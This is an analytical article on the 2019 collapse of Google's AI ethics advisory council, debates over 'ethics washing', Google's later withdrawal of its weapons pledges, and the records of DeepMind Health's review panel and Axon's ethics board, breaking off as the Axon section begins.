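# The collapse of Google's AI ethics council and the debate over ethics washing and corporate oversight

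## How Google's council was formed, opposed and closed

The Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) was a group of eight outside experts whom Google appointed to advise it on the ethics of artificial intelligence. Google announced the council on 26 March 2019 and closed it nine days later, on 4 April, before its first meeting. Opposition centred on one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition for her removal, and another member withdrew before Google closed the council.

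The council gave no advice, but writers still cite it as a short, well-documented case of a company trying to get outside ethical advice and failing in public. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti opened her article in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) with it to illustrate the tensions around corporate talk of "ethics". Critics have used it as an example of ethics washing, a show of ethical concern without conduct to match. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compares the council's eight seats with the 22 on Meta's Oversight Board and uses one council member as an example of how people leave such bodies.

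### Project Maven and the AI Principles

The council stemmed from a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google supplied technology for the programme. In April 2018 thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). Google then said it would not renew the contract. Days later, on 7 June 2018, it published its AI Principles.

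Google set out seven objectives in its AI principles. Its AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be made available for uses that fit these aims. Google also listed four kinds of applications it would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. It made a large exception to the first, reserving the right to proceed with a risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

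Pichai did not specify how Google would be accountable for following its own principles, CBS News noted at the time in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

### What the council was meant to do

Google announced the council's terms in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019). Members would consider some of the hardest questions arising under the company's AI Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They would serve through 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions. Members would speak for themselves, not for their institutions. Futurism reported that the work was unpaid.

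| Member | Position in March 2019 |
|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Behavioural economist and privacy researcher, Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bubacarr Bah | Mathematician, African Institute for Mathematical Sciences, South Africa |
| Joanna Bryson | Researcher in AI and psychology, University of Bath |
| William J. Burns | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; former US deputy secretary of state |
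| De Kai | Researcher in language processing and machine learning, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| Luciano Floridi | Philosopher of information and digital ethics, University of Oxford |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive of Trumbull, an automation and data company in energy and defence |
| Kay Coles James | President, the Heritage Foundation |

Under these terms, the council could make recommendations, but Google could decline them. The members would have had some say over their subjects, since Kent Walker, the Google executive who presented the council, said that the company wanted to see "what agenda they want to set", as NDTV reported. Decisions stayed with separate internal bodies, which 9to5Google (2019) described on the day of the launch. A "responsible innovation team" made the first assessments, and a group of senior experts and a council of senior executives dealt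 with the most difficult cases. After the outside council closed, Joanna Bryson wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that it "was never meant" to have executive control of Google.

Bryson also gave the clearest account of the planned first meeting. Google had drafted a policy on face recognition and wanted the members to "stress test" it for a full day, which she estimated was at least a quarter of the time the company expected from them.

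### From announcement to closure

Google presented the council on 26 March at a conference in San Francisco. (Bietti's article gives the date as 26 May, a misprint.) Acquisti was the first member to leave, announcing on Twitter on 30 March that he would not take up the role. He wrote that he cared about fairness, rights and inclusion but did not believe that this was "the right forum", and he declined to say more. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe his exit as a protest against the way Google had set up the board, which may well be right, although Acquisti never gave that reason.

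On 1 April a group called Googlers Against Transphobia published an open letter demanding that Google remove James. By 5:30 p.m. Eastern time that day, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Later accounts give different totals because the number kept rising. On 4 April the organisers counted over 2,300 employees and over 300 outside supporters, in a message that Common Dreams (2019) reproduced. Three days later, O'Brien and Lerman's Associated Press report, *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, put the number of employees at more than 2,400. Bietti's figure is 2,556. About 2,500 is a reasonable round number for the final total.

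The letter asked only for James's removal, but critics also objected to Gibbens. According to the biography Google (2019) issued with the announcement, she trained at the US Air Force Academy, managed engineering and logistics for the Global Hawk drone, and then led a company with defence business. Employees had forced Google out of a drone contract less than a year earlier, and for some of them her appointment revived that dispute.

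The other members now had to explain why they were staying. Floridi said publicly that asking for James's advice was "a grave error". In a statement printed in Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019), he added that he had recommended her removal, and he asked what the right moral stance would be if Google kept her. Bryson, a self-described liberal, chose to stay and told the Associated Press that political diversity on the panel made sense.

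Google closed the council on 4 April with a note at the top of its original announcement. The company wrote that "in the current environment" the council could not function as Google had wanted, that it was "going back to the drawing board", and that it would find other ways of getting outside opinions. The note did not mention James or the petition.

Google explained the closure more fully at a Senate hearing on 16 July 2019, where Senator Ted Cruz accused it of dissolving the council to please employees who could not tolerate a conservative. Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs, denied this. He said that the signers made up about 2% of the workforce and that the council had become unviable because members other than James were dropping out, according to del Guidice (2019), *Ted Cruz Presses Executive on Why Google Disbanded Panel*, published by a news outlet that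 Heritage then owned. In its written reply, included in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Questions for the Record for Karan Bhatia*, Google again blamed "resignations or threats of resignations". It did not address Cruz's question about whether it had considered finding replacements for James or for those who left.

Bhatia's and Cruz's accounts are closer than either man acknowledged. Acquisti was the only member the press could name as having withdrawn, but Floridi, who shared the petitioners' objection, had nearly announced his own withdrawal. The petition may therefore have influenced Google indirectly, by making it hard for other members to serve alongside James, whatever the executives thought of the 2%.

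### The dispute over who belonged on it

The letter called James "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". As evidence it cited several of her tweets, including one against the Equality Act, a bill to prohibit discrimination on the basis of sex, sexual orientation and gender identity (Kowitt, 2019, *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*). An employee who helped to draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that AI systems make mistakes, that some have misidentified transgender people, and that the mistakes fall on the same groups that, in the employee's view, Heritage's policies aim to harm. On this argument, Google had asked an opponent of legal protection for these groups to advise it on how its technology should treat them. Google's defenders tended to hear the objection as a complaint about offensive opinions. The petitioners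 wanted representatives of vulnerable communities "at the center of decision-making".

It also accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the people at risk. MIT Technology Review noted that Pichai met President Trump around the time of the announcement and, based only on that timing, suggested that Google may have chosen James and Gibbens as a gesture to its right-wing critics.

James (2019) answered in the Washington Post that April with *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*. She wrote that she had accepted the invitation to offer a conservative's perspective and to test her thinking on people who might disagree with it. Her foundation relied on Google's products and worried about reports that the company suppressed conservative voices, so being invited had reassured her. She found the charge of bigotry odd, as "a 69-year-old black woman who grew up fighting segregation".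 In 1961, at age 12, she was one of two dozen black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, where other pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She accused Google of giving in to "a rage mob" and regretted that her fellow council members could no longer question her about any contradiction they saw between her policy views and what she called her unconditional acceptance of every human being.

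Her reply addressed the insult better than the petitioners' argument. She did not discuss the tweets or her position on the Equality Act, which were the basis of their case.

Google published no reasons for choosing the council's members. The closest thing to an official rationale is Bryson's account of what people at the company told her. They had looked for members who knew things that Google did not know in-house, came from across "broad spectrums", would be forceful and critical whatever the consequences, and could still sit at a table, listen and change their minds. James was not a strange choice by these criteria, and Bryson thought that Google had assembled exactly the council it wanted. But her post appeared only after the council closed, so during its nine days the public had the eight members' names without an explanation. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at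 Santa Clara University, believed that more context might have changed the discussion. The members also learned late who their colleagues were, from an email that Bryson admits she put off reading closely.

Raicu was one of a dozen specialists who assessed the council's failure in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Three of the others criticized the council's membership for reasons beyond James's inclusion.

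Patrick Lin, a philosopher at Cal Poly, thought the council had too few ethicists. Floridi was its only philosopher, and Lin compared it to a council on AI law with a single lawyer. Bryson's post said that this was a technology council and "not an ethics board", so not everyone on it needed to know ethics. That is only partly convincing as a reply, because Google called its AI Principles "an ethical charter" and asked the council to consider the challenges that arose under them. Readers could fairly expect trained ethicists to do much of that work.

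Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, argued that companies should seek out people who are experts on "their own lived experiences", above all those most at risk from AI, and that Google should build paid community reviews into its product development. Adding more professors of ethics would not have met these demands. Bryson says that the council was supposed to bring together people with lived experiences as different as possible, but that Google did not intend any member to represent a particular class of people. Buolamwini and the petitioners disagreed with Google on principle, because they thought that the risk the technology posed to people gave them a claim to be included.

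Jake Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, blamed the idea of "viewpoint diversity", which he thought had put James on the council. He argued that balancing political opinions ignores who gets hurt. The worst harms of automated decisions are likely to fall on politically marginal groups that have no control over how a system classifies them, he said, and Google had given more weight to a range of opinions than to what he called James's "open hatred" of transgender people. James would reject that description, but Metcalf's point about where the harms fall does not depend on it.

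Changing the council's members would not have given it more power. Even if Google had replaced James, appointed three more ethicists and given seats to people whom face recognition misidentifies, the council would still have met four times a year and made recommendations that Google's executives were free to ignore. Raicu doubted that four meetings could alter the course of research or products, and Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness wanted a group with the authority to refuse projects. The dispute over James's seat became moot when the council closed on 4 April, but the question of power applies to any board that a company sets up to advise itself, and it is central to most of the later debate.

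## What "ethics washing" means and whether the council was a case of it

In December 2019, eight months after Google's council closed, the journalist Karen Hao wrote in MIT Technology Review that it was "the most acute example" of ethics washing in AI. Many other commentators also saw the council as ethics washing. Whether they were right depends partly on what they meant by the term. Some writers use it for a motive, such as wanting to keep regulators away, and others for a gap between what a company says about ethics and what it does.

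### Where the term came from

"Ethics washing" follows the pattern of "greenwashing", which the biologist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 for hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake and saved money on laundry. *Ethics as an escape from regulation. From “ethics-washing” to ethics-shopping?* (Wagner, 2018) credited the term to a talk Chris Marsden gave at a Cambridge conference in May 2018.

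Wagner, a technology policy researcher in Vienna, thought companies and governments were treating ethics as the easy alternative to regulation. He described a panel on which a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, kept stressing how ethically DeepMind behaved. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that.

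Wagner still wanted companies to take ethics seriously, and he proposed six minimum conditions for judging whether they do. A company should involve the people affected early and often, accept independent outside oversight, and explain how it reaches decisions. It should also keep to a stable list of standards, not substitute ethics for human rights, and say what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. Google's council would have brought in some outsiders, but its eight members would have advised the company four times a year, without power to oversee it. The planned summary of their discussions would not have included Google's reasons for taking or refusing their advice.

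The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge famous in Europe. He was one of 52 experts whom the European Commission had asked to write ethics guidelines for AI, which it published on 8 April 2019, four days after Google closed its council. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the group first asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the retailer Zalando, to define what nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as China does, automatically identifying people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

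Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". In slides for a European Parliament panel on 19 March, Metzinger (2019) already reported that no non-negotiable lines remained. The final guidelines refer to "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document. Companies and their lobbying associations held 26 of the group's 52 seats, and ethics specialists held four.

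Metzinger had lost the argument he was describing, but others support his account. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, also said the industry side had the term removed, and named the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Bietti's article in *Technology Ethics in Action* cites two researchers who recorded corporate members insisting that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document".

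At least one cut came from outside industry. Luciano Floridi, who had just served on Google's council, and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the expert group unless it dropped a section on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness. Metzinger thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject, though he called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces.

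He used "ethics washing" to describe a motive. In a speech covered by Times Higher Education, he told university leaders that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. There is some evidence of delay in Brussels, where the expert group suspended its discussion of possible laws in November 2018 to finish the ethics guidelines on time. It is harder to argue that companies avoided regulation, since the European Union adopted an AI Act in 2024 that bans certain uses outright, including some kinds of social scoring.

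### A definition that outsiders can apply

Justin Biddle, John Nelson and Olajide Olugbade, three technology policy researchers, gave a more exact definition of ethics washing in April 2025. They had searched an academic database a year earlier and found only 20 English-language documents that used the term in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Fifteen defined it, and their overlapping definitions all described a signal about ethics combined with an intention or behaviour that does not sufficiently match it. The intention might be to win good publicity or forestall regulation, while the behaviour might be exaggerating one's virtue or failing to meet one's stated commitments.

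The three authors chose the behavioural version, which defines ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. They do not object to talk of intentions, but they write for customers, voters and journalists, who cannot know what executives intend but can sometimes see what a company does.

Under this definition, a company can be guilty of ethics washing even if its people are sincere, because worried, well-meaning people can still fail to do what the company advertises. A company that funds ethics purely for publicity but keeps every promise is not ethics washing, and neither is one that behaves terribly but never mentions ethics. The authors accept this last result, and they leave open how closely a company's conduct must match what it signals.

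The two versions require different evidence about Google's council. Under Metzinger's, a critic would have to show that Google set up the council to delay regulation, and no one has produced a document or witness showing this. Bryson, the only member who wrote at length about her dealings with the company, gave an account that suggests otherwise. The people she talked to at Google seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what face recognition could do. Under the behavioural version, their distress doesn't decide the question, and a critic needs only to compare what Google advertised with what it did.

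### The case against the council

Put as an argument, the charge runs roughly like this:

1. By announcing the council, Google signalled a commitment to ethical AI.
2. The council could not have changed what Google decided.
3. A company that signals such a commitment through a body that cannot change its decisions, and does nothing else to match the signal, is ethics washing.

The council was a case of ethics washing if Google also did nothing else to act on the commitment to ethics that the council signaled. Critics seldom state that extra assumption, though their conclusion depends on it.

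Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade offer the strongest support for the claim that the council could not have changed anything. They use a 1971 theory of power inside organisations by David Hickson and four colleagues. According to this theory, a department has power when other departments depend on it so heavily that closing it would seriously disrupt the whole organisation. To have power, a department must, to at least some degree, cope with uncertainty for the others, be hard to replace, and be central to the organisation's work. An ethics office that lacks even one of these qualities has no power, and the three authors conclude that such an office is merely symbolic.

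An ethics office copes with uncertainty, in their sense, if it influences decisions whose effects are hard to foresee, such as whether to release a product. The council was going to spend a day on face recognition, which is a very good example of such uncertainty. But the members would have discussed the uncertainty while Google's executives went on managing it, and the three authors do not think the council met this condition.

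The council looks better when judged by how hard it was to replace. Google told Bryson that it had chosen people with knowledge it lacked in-house. But when Google closed the council, it promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions, so it evidently believed it could manage without these eight members.

The council plainly fails on centrality. An office is central if its work connects with that of other departments and the organisation's main business would soon suffer if that work stopped. Meeting four times a year, the council could hardly have achieved that. According to the paper, even if the council had lasted longer, it could have vanished without much effect on Google's research and development.

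So the council had no power in Hickson's sense, but it is less clear that this counts against it. The theory explains why some departments of an organisation can get their way with others, and the three authors themselves define an ethics office as a subunit of the organisation. Google's council was a group of outsiders. A court is also well outside a company's daily work, but its rulings are not symbolic because it has legal authority. The council's problem, then, was that it lacked such authority, and centrality had little to do with it. Outside advisers who became central to Google's product development would also have lost much of what made them outsiders.

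The theory does fit two groups inside Google, the responsible innovation team that made the first assessments and the senior executives who took the hardest cases. The case against the council omits both. If they sometimes stopped or changed a project, Google was doing something to back up what it signaled, whatever one thinks of the council.

The step from "powerless" to "symbolic" is also doubtful. The paper considers an ethics office that only puts up flyers about social responsibility, and grants that the flyers might lead some researchers to think about harms they would otherwise have missed. It therefore does not claim that every company with a powerless ethics office is ethics washing. But the concession goes further than that. The paper defines a symbolic office as one that does not in fact promote ethical conduct, and the flyers do promote it a little. Either that influence is a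 small amount of power, in which case advice may have some too, or an office can be powerless without being symbolic. In either case, it does not follow from the council's lack of power that it was only for show.

Because the council never met, any claim about its influence is hypothetical. The best evidence is the plan for its first meeting, which was to discuss a face recognition policy that was still a proposal. That was a sensible time to ask for advice, since changing a draft is much easier for a company than withdrawing a product. But Bryson, who agreed to serve and then defended the project, is not a neutral witness, and planning to spend a day listening did not commit Google to acting on what it heard. Google could have ignored the members, but nobody knows whether it would have, so the claim that the council "could not have changed what Google decided" is too strong.

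How strong a signal the council sent is also disputed. Google said openly that the members would offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work", so the council's lack of a veto did not in itself make the announcement deceptive. Critics can answer that most people never read a council's terms, and that they will take a panel of distinguished names attached to an "ethical charter" as a sign of independent oversight. That is a fair point about such announcements, but it makes the charge depend on what readers inferred, and the three authors give no rule for deciding how far a company must live up to those inferences.

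On the behavioural definition, the council was at most an unfinished case. Google built something that it could have used for show at almost no cost, and closed it before anyone could see whether it would. The three authors also offer a test on which Google did worse. They argue that a company that advertises its ethics owes good-faith answers to people who question it, and that a failure to answer is some reason to suspect ethics washing, though not proof. Google never published its reasons for choosing the members, and it did not answer a senator's written question about whether it had considered replacing those who left. These omissions justify some suspicion, but not Hao's superlative.

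### Green's critique and Bietti's reply

Ben Green, the editor of *Technology Ethics in Action*, argues in his introduction that the failings of corporate ethics may be "features rather than bugs", an objection that applies regardless of what any one council would have done. In his account, companies publish principles so abstract that almost anyone can agree to them (he cites a count of 84 sets of AI guidelines with much the same contents) and give no one the authority to enforce them. They direct attention to the choices of individual engineers and away from business models that depend on collecting personal data, and they adopt the ethical reforms that suit the business. Jake Metcalf and two colleagues, whose fieldwork in Silicon Valley Green draws on, found that showing off how seriously a company takes ethics could matter more than changing a product.

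Some of Green's examples are stronger than others. Microsoft published AI principles, promised not to deploy face recognition where it would endanger democratic freedoms, and then invested in AnyVision, an Israeli company whose face recognition supported military surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. That investment is hard to reconcile with the promise. Green also points out that Google was aggressively seeking new Pentagon contracts a few years after giving up Project Maven. But Google's 2018 principles expressly allowed military work that didn't involve weapons, so seeking the contracts did not in itself break a promise. The examples support the claim that ethical talk rarely stops profitable work. They do less to show that it keeps regulators away, which is the other half of Green's accusation.

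Green thinks ethics has value and that the real dispute is over who gets to define it. Other critics have been less careful. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) objects to the habit of dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse the word "ethics". Her later article cites the example of Philip Alston, a human rights lawyer who joked at a 2018 conference that he wanted to "strangle ethics". She also criticises writers who treat ethics as an alternative to law or justice. People who want a law against police face recognition have moral reasons for it, and they need those reasons to decide what the law should forbid.

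Bietti uses moral reasoning to condemn most corporate ethics boards, on three grounds.

The work does little good, because the company pays for it and sets its limits. She attributes IBM's June 2020 decision to stop selling general-purpose face recognition to political pressure after the killing of George Floyd, not to IBM's internal ethics process. She also cites Google's dismissal of the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell as evidence of how companies police such work.

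It also loses much of its value as moral inquiry. An adviser who is allowed to help correct a face recognition system that misidentifies black people, but not to ask whether the police should have it at all, can examine only part of the moral problem.

She argues that even sincere and useful work can mislead the public by making a contested practice look settled. Her example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which rules on individual posts. While people argue over its rulings, the company keeps designing its news feed as it likes.

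Bietti allows for exceptions, and Google's council fits her argument only in part. Within a week it had provoked a petition and a much wider argument about corporate power, so it did not settle anything for the public. Her point about limits on inquiry applies better, because Google wrote the face recognition policy and then asked the members to test it. Their published terms left them free to reply that Google should stay out of face recognition altogether, but Google had no obligation to consider that answer.

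### When Google dropped its pledges

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its AI Principles. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) confirmed the removal from screenshots of the earlier page. The section had ruled out, among other things, weapons and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help to injure them (Data Center Dynamics), and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (Jersey Evening Post, 2025).

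James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, gave the company's reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post published the same day. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and international bodies had published standards companies could now follow. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they believed democracies should win, and said that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments to support national security. These are reasons for working with armed forces, but they don't obviously justify dropping a promise about weapons, and the post never mentions that promise. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred its reporters back to the post, according to Fortune (2025). Under Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade's rule about answering critics,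 that is a worse failure than anything Google did over the council.

Google still makes ethical commitments. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and says it will assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh" the risks. It also promised to weigh benefits against risks in 2018, but it then ruled out weapons and surveillance that broke accepted norms, whatever the benefits. Now it weighs those uses like any other. The EU expert group had made much the same change when it replaced red lines with tensions to be weighed. Wagner's condition of a stable list of standards is not met here either, because Google could rewrite the list by itself.

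Under the behavioural definition, withdrawing the pledges removed one way of ethics washing, because a company cannot break a promise it has taken back. The term describes a gap between what a company says about its conduct and what it does, so a company can close the gap by claiming less, without behaving any better.

Google's conduct since then shows why the distinction matters. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", The Next Web reported. The old pledge might not have forbidden the deal, since Gemini's principal purpose is not to serve as a weapon. But Google would have had great difficulty showing that it was keeping the pledge under such broad terms and on networks that outsiders cannot inspect. Without the pledge, it did not have to show this. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign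 classified deal* (2026), a spokesperson still maintained that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that wording leaves Google to judge what is appropriate.

Two months before the agreement, however, Google had pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon drone swarm contest after an internal ethics review. So its review process could still stop a project, even with no public pledge behind it. This one withdrawal is not enough to show whether Google was exercising real restraint or had what the three authors call a selectively committed ethics office, one with genuine power that the company heeds only when it is convenient.

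The removal also casts some doubt on the view that the 2018 pledges were for show from the start. Google would have had little reason to delete a promise that constrained nobody, so it evidently found this one inconvenient. It had made the promise under pressure from employees, and Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade think employees' threats to leave are among the few things that can give ethics any weight inside a company. By 2026 that pressure had weakened. Fortune (2026) reported that close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified agreement, but this time the management did not give way. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, by the journalist Sam Biddle (2026), reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined in 2023 while the pledges still stood, resigned in October over Google's military contracts.

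Google still presents itself as bound by its principles. In its February responsibility report, Google (2026) wrote that its work "continues to be guided by" them and acknowledged that it had updated them the year before. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner reports that Hassabis has insisted they "haven't changed". Hassabis may mean that the underlying values are the same, but the text is different, and it is much harder to show that Google has broken the new version.

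## What outside advisers can do without binding authority

After Google closed its council, several of the specialists MIT Technology Review consulted wanted any successor to have power over the company. Sam Gregory wanted the group to be able to refuse projects and to judge them by established human rights law. Rashida Richardson, then director of policy research at the AI Now Institute, wrote that a board needs "real oversight authority". She also wanted companies to publish how they choose members and what the members' role is, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a board is a moral compass or "another rubber stamp".

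Evan Selinger, a philosopher at Rochester Institute of Technology, traced the problem to Google's AI Principles. People in universities, civil society and technology companies had told him that the principles were loose enough that Google wouldn't have to give up any long-term growth. He thought a board with strong powers would help if it had to meet open standards, but that without those standards it could become part of the ethics washing.

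Meg Leta Jones, who taught communication, culture and technology at Georgetown University, rejected ethics boards altogether. She wrote that they are "nobody's day job" and that their occasional conversations offer insight at best and give companies cover at worst. She wanted to strengthen companies' opponents instead. Giving boards a veto would not fully meet her objection, because part-time members would still depend on the company to tell them about the projects they could block.

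Google's council never met, so its history cannot settle this disagreement. The records of DeepMind Health's review panel and Axon's ethics board are much more informative because each worked for years without binding authority.

### What a contract can and cannot enforce

A board has binding authority over a company only if the company agrees to it. *How to design an AI ethics board* describes how such an agreement could work. A board made up of employees is poorly suited to it, because management can disband the board at will and nobody can enforce its decisions. An outside board can be a separate legal entity, such as a nonprofit, and sign a contract in which the company promises to follow its decisions. The contract can set penalties for breaking that promise and let the company override the board under stated conditions, for example if the company's directors vote to do so by the same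 majority as the board's decision.

If such a board votes against releasing a product and the company releases it anyway, the paper concludes that the board still cannot force the company to comply. The worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, and a rich company might decide that the product is worth the penalty. Even so, a contract makes defiance more expensive and much harder to pass off as an ordinary difference of opinion. The three authors expect few companies to sign one, because signing would reduce their power, and note that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over.

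Members without a contract can still apply pressure by publishing their advice, resigning or threatening to resign. Employees can also threaten to leave, and shareholders can press the management. Such pressure gives the company a reason not to ignore the board, but its strength depends on how much the company minds bad publicity or losing staff. Google's employees showed that staff pressure can be strong, although they used it against the council.

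To use publicity, members must also know something worth publishing and be free to publish it. An outside board has only public information and whatever the company shares. According to the paper, a company may withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents. DeepMind Health's panel started with unusually good protection against this.

### DeepMind Health's review panel

When DeepMind founded its health unit in February 2016, it also announced a panel of independent reviewers. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital clinicians to blood results suggesting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In late 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients for testing the app.

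Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, personally chose the nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, most of whom worked in health, technology or public policy. He said he wanted people who would "yell at us". Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, became the chair. The panel's first report (2017) described terms that few corporate advisers have. Members signed no confidentiality agreements and could speak to the press at any time. They had £50,000 a year to hire experts they chose, and when they spent £59,315 in the first year, DeepMind agreed to raise the budget. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies to copy the model.

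The reviewers were unpaid at first, to show their independence. Within a year they decided that this could not continue, because the workload was heavy and some had no employer willing to donate their time. They considered asking a foundation to pay them but preferred an honorarium from DeepMind. They and the company agreed on £6,157 a year, the rate for a non-executive director in the National Health Service (NHS).

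The second report, by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), described other changes to the terms. The panel's chair would now help to nominate new members, but Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI, would have the final say. This made the panel slightly more independent, since Suleyman had picked the first reviewers by himself. The panel also lost a little independence by agreeing to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

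The panel's record on the Royal Free data, its most serious subject, supports Jones, because a magazine and a regulator had got results before the panel published anything. A law firm that the reviewers hired advised them that DeepMind had handled the records only on the hospital's behalf, and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence. The hospital was therefore legally responsible for any failure of data protection. The day before the panel published this, the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law. The reviewers also criticised the original data agreement as unclear, but DeepMind and the hospital had already replaced it in November 2016, after an article in New Scientist that April.

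The reviewers were more useful on matters that journalists and regulators were less likely to examine. They commissioned security consultants, who tested the app and its data centre and found 11 weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium. Ergonomics specialists found that clinicians could not use the screen in surgical gloves, and recommended a warning for users who lost their signal. DeepMind had developed the warning by the following year, but the glove problem still needed attention.

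In its published reply, *Independent Reviewers* (2017), DeepMind Health promised to deal with the security findings and to publish all its future NHS contracts. It also accepted that it should have involved patients earlier. In 2018 the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel said that public engagement had changed most, thanks to new patient events and a user group. But the panel found that the gap in communication about DeepMind Health's relationship with Google, the subject that worried the public most, was as conspicuous as it had been a year earlier.

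Generous access did not guarantee that every reviewer understood what they saw. In Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data*, a DeepMind representative said after a briefing on the first report that one reviewer, Eileen Burbidge, may have been "misspeaking" about Streams, which used no AI techniques. The panel's written report had described Streams correctly, so the mistake may have been hers alone. But she made it after a year of scrutiny, which gives some support to Jones's doubts about part-time advisers.

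In 2018 DeepMind Health's reviewers examined the weakness of their own position. The unit had promised to behave better than the law required, but Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, might order it to stop, or a new chief executive might change course. "Could this all be ended?" the reviewers asked. They recommended that the unit find ways to ensure it kept its promises even where no law required it to.

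In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, Dominic King (2018) replied for the company that its contracts required it to use patient data only on the hospitals' instructions. He said the company was still working out its business model and would share its ideas later. He gave no answer about promises outside the contracts.

Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the unit would move to Google, which ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. A spokesperson said the panel had been designed for a British entity and was unlikely to suit "a global effort", according to a Financial Times report reprinted by BIIA as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. That is a fair reason to redesign the panel, but it does not explain why a larger business with the same patients' records needed no such panel at all.

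Julia Powles, a researcher at New York University's law school, told the Financial Times that DeepMind's promise never to connect health data with Google had always been meaningless "without a contractual back-up". Huppert was confident that the data were safe because of a different safeguard, the hospitals' control over them. DeepMind (2018) also said in its announcement that decisions about patient data would stay with the hospitals. Unlike the hospitals, the panel had no contract to rely on, only the company's goodwill.

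Techzine's *Google also disbanded AI watchdog focused on health care*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, also describes disputes behind the scenes over the panel's access to information, whether its recommendations were binding, and how independent DeepMind remained from Google. Some members reportedly felt that DeepMind gave them too little information to do their work. This is hard to reconcile with Huppert's 2017 statement that the company had been "very open with us". Relations may have worsened as the move to Google approached, or members may have disagreed with one another. Techzine doesn't name the members who complained.

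### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American maker of Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. Members received $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, with two official meetings a year. *How to design an AI ethics board* puts the board at 11 members, citing its 2019 report, while The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* puts it at 12 in 2022. Twelve people took part in the board's last known vote, which fits the second figure.

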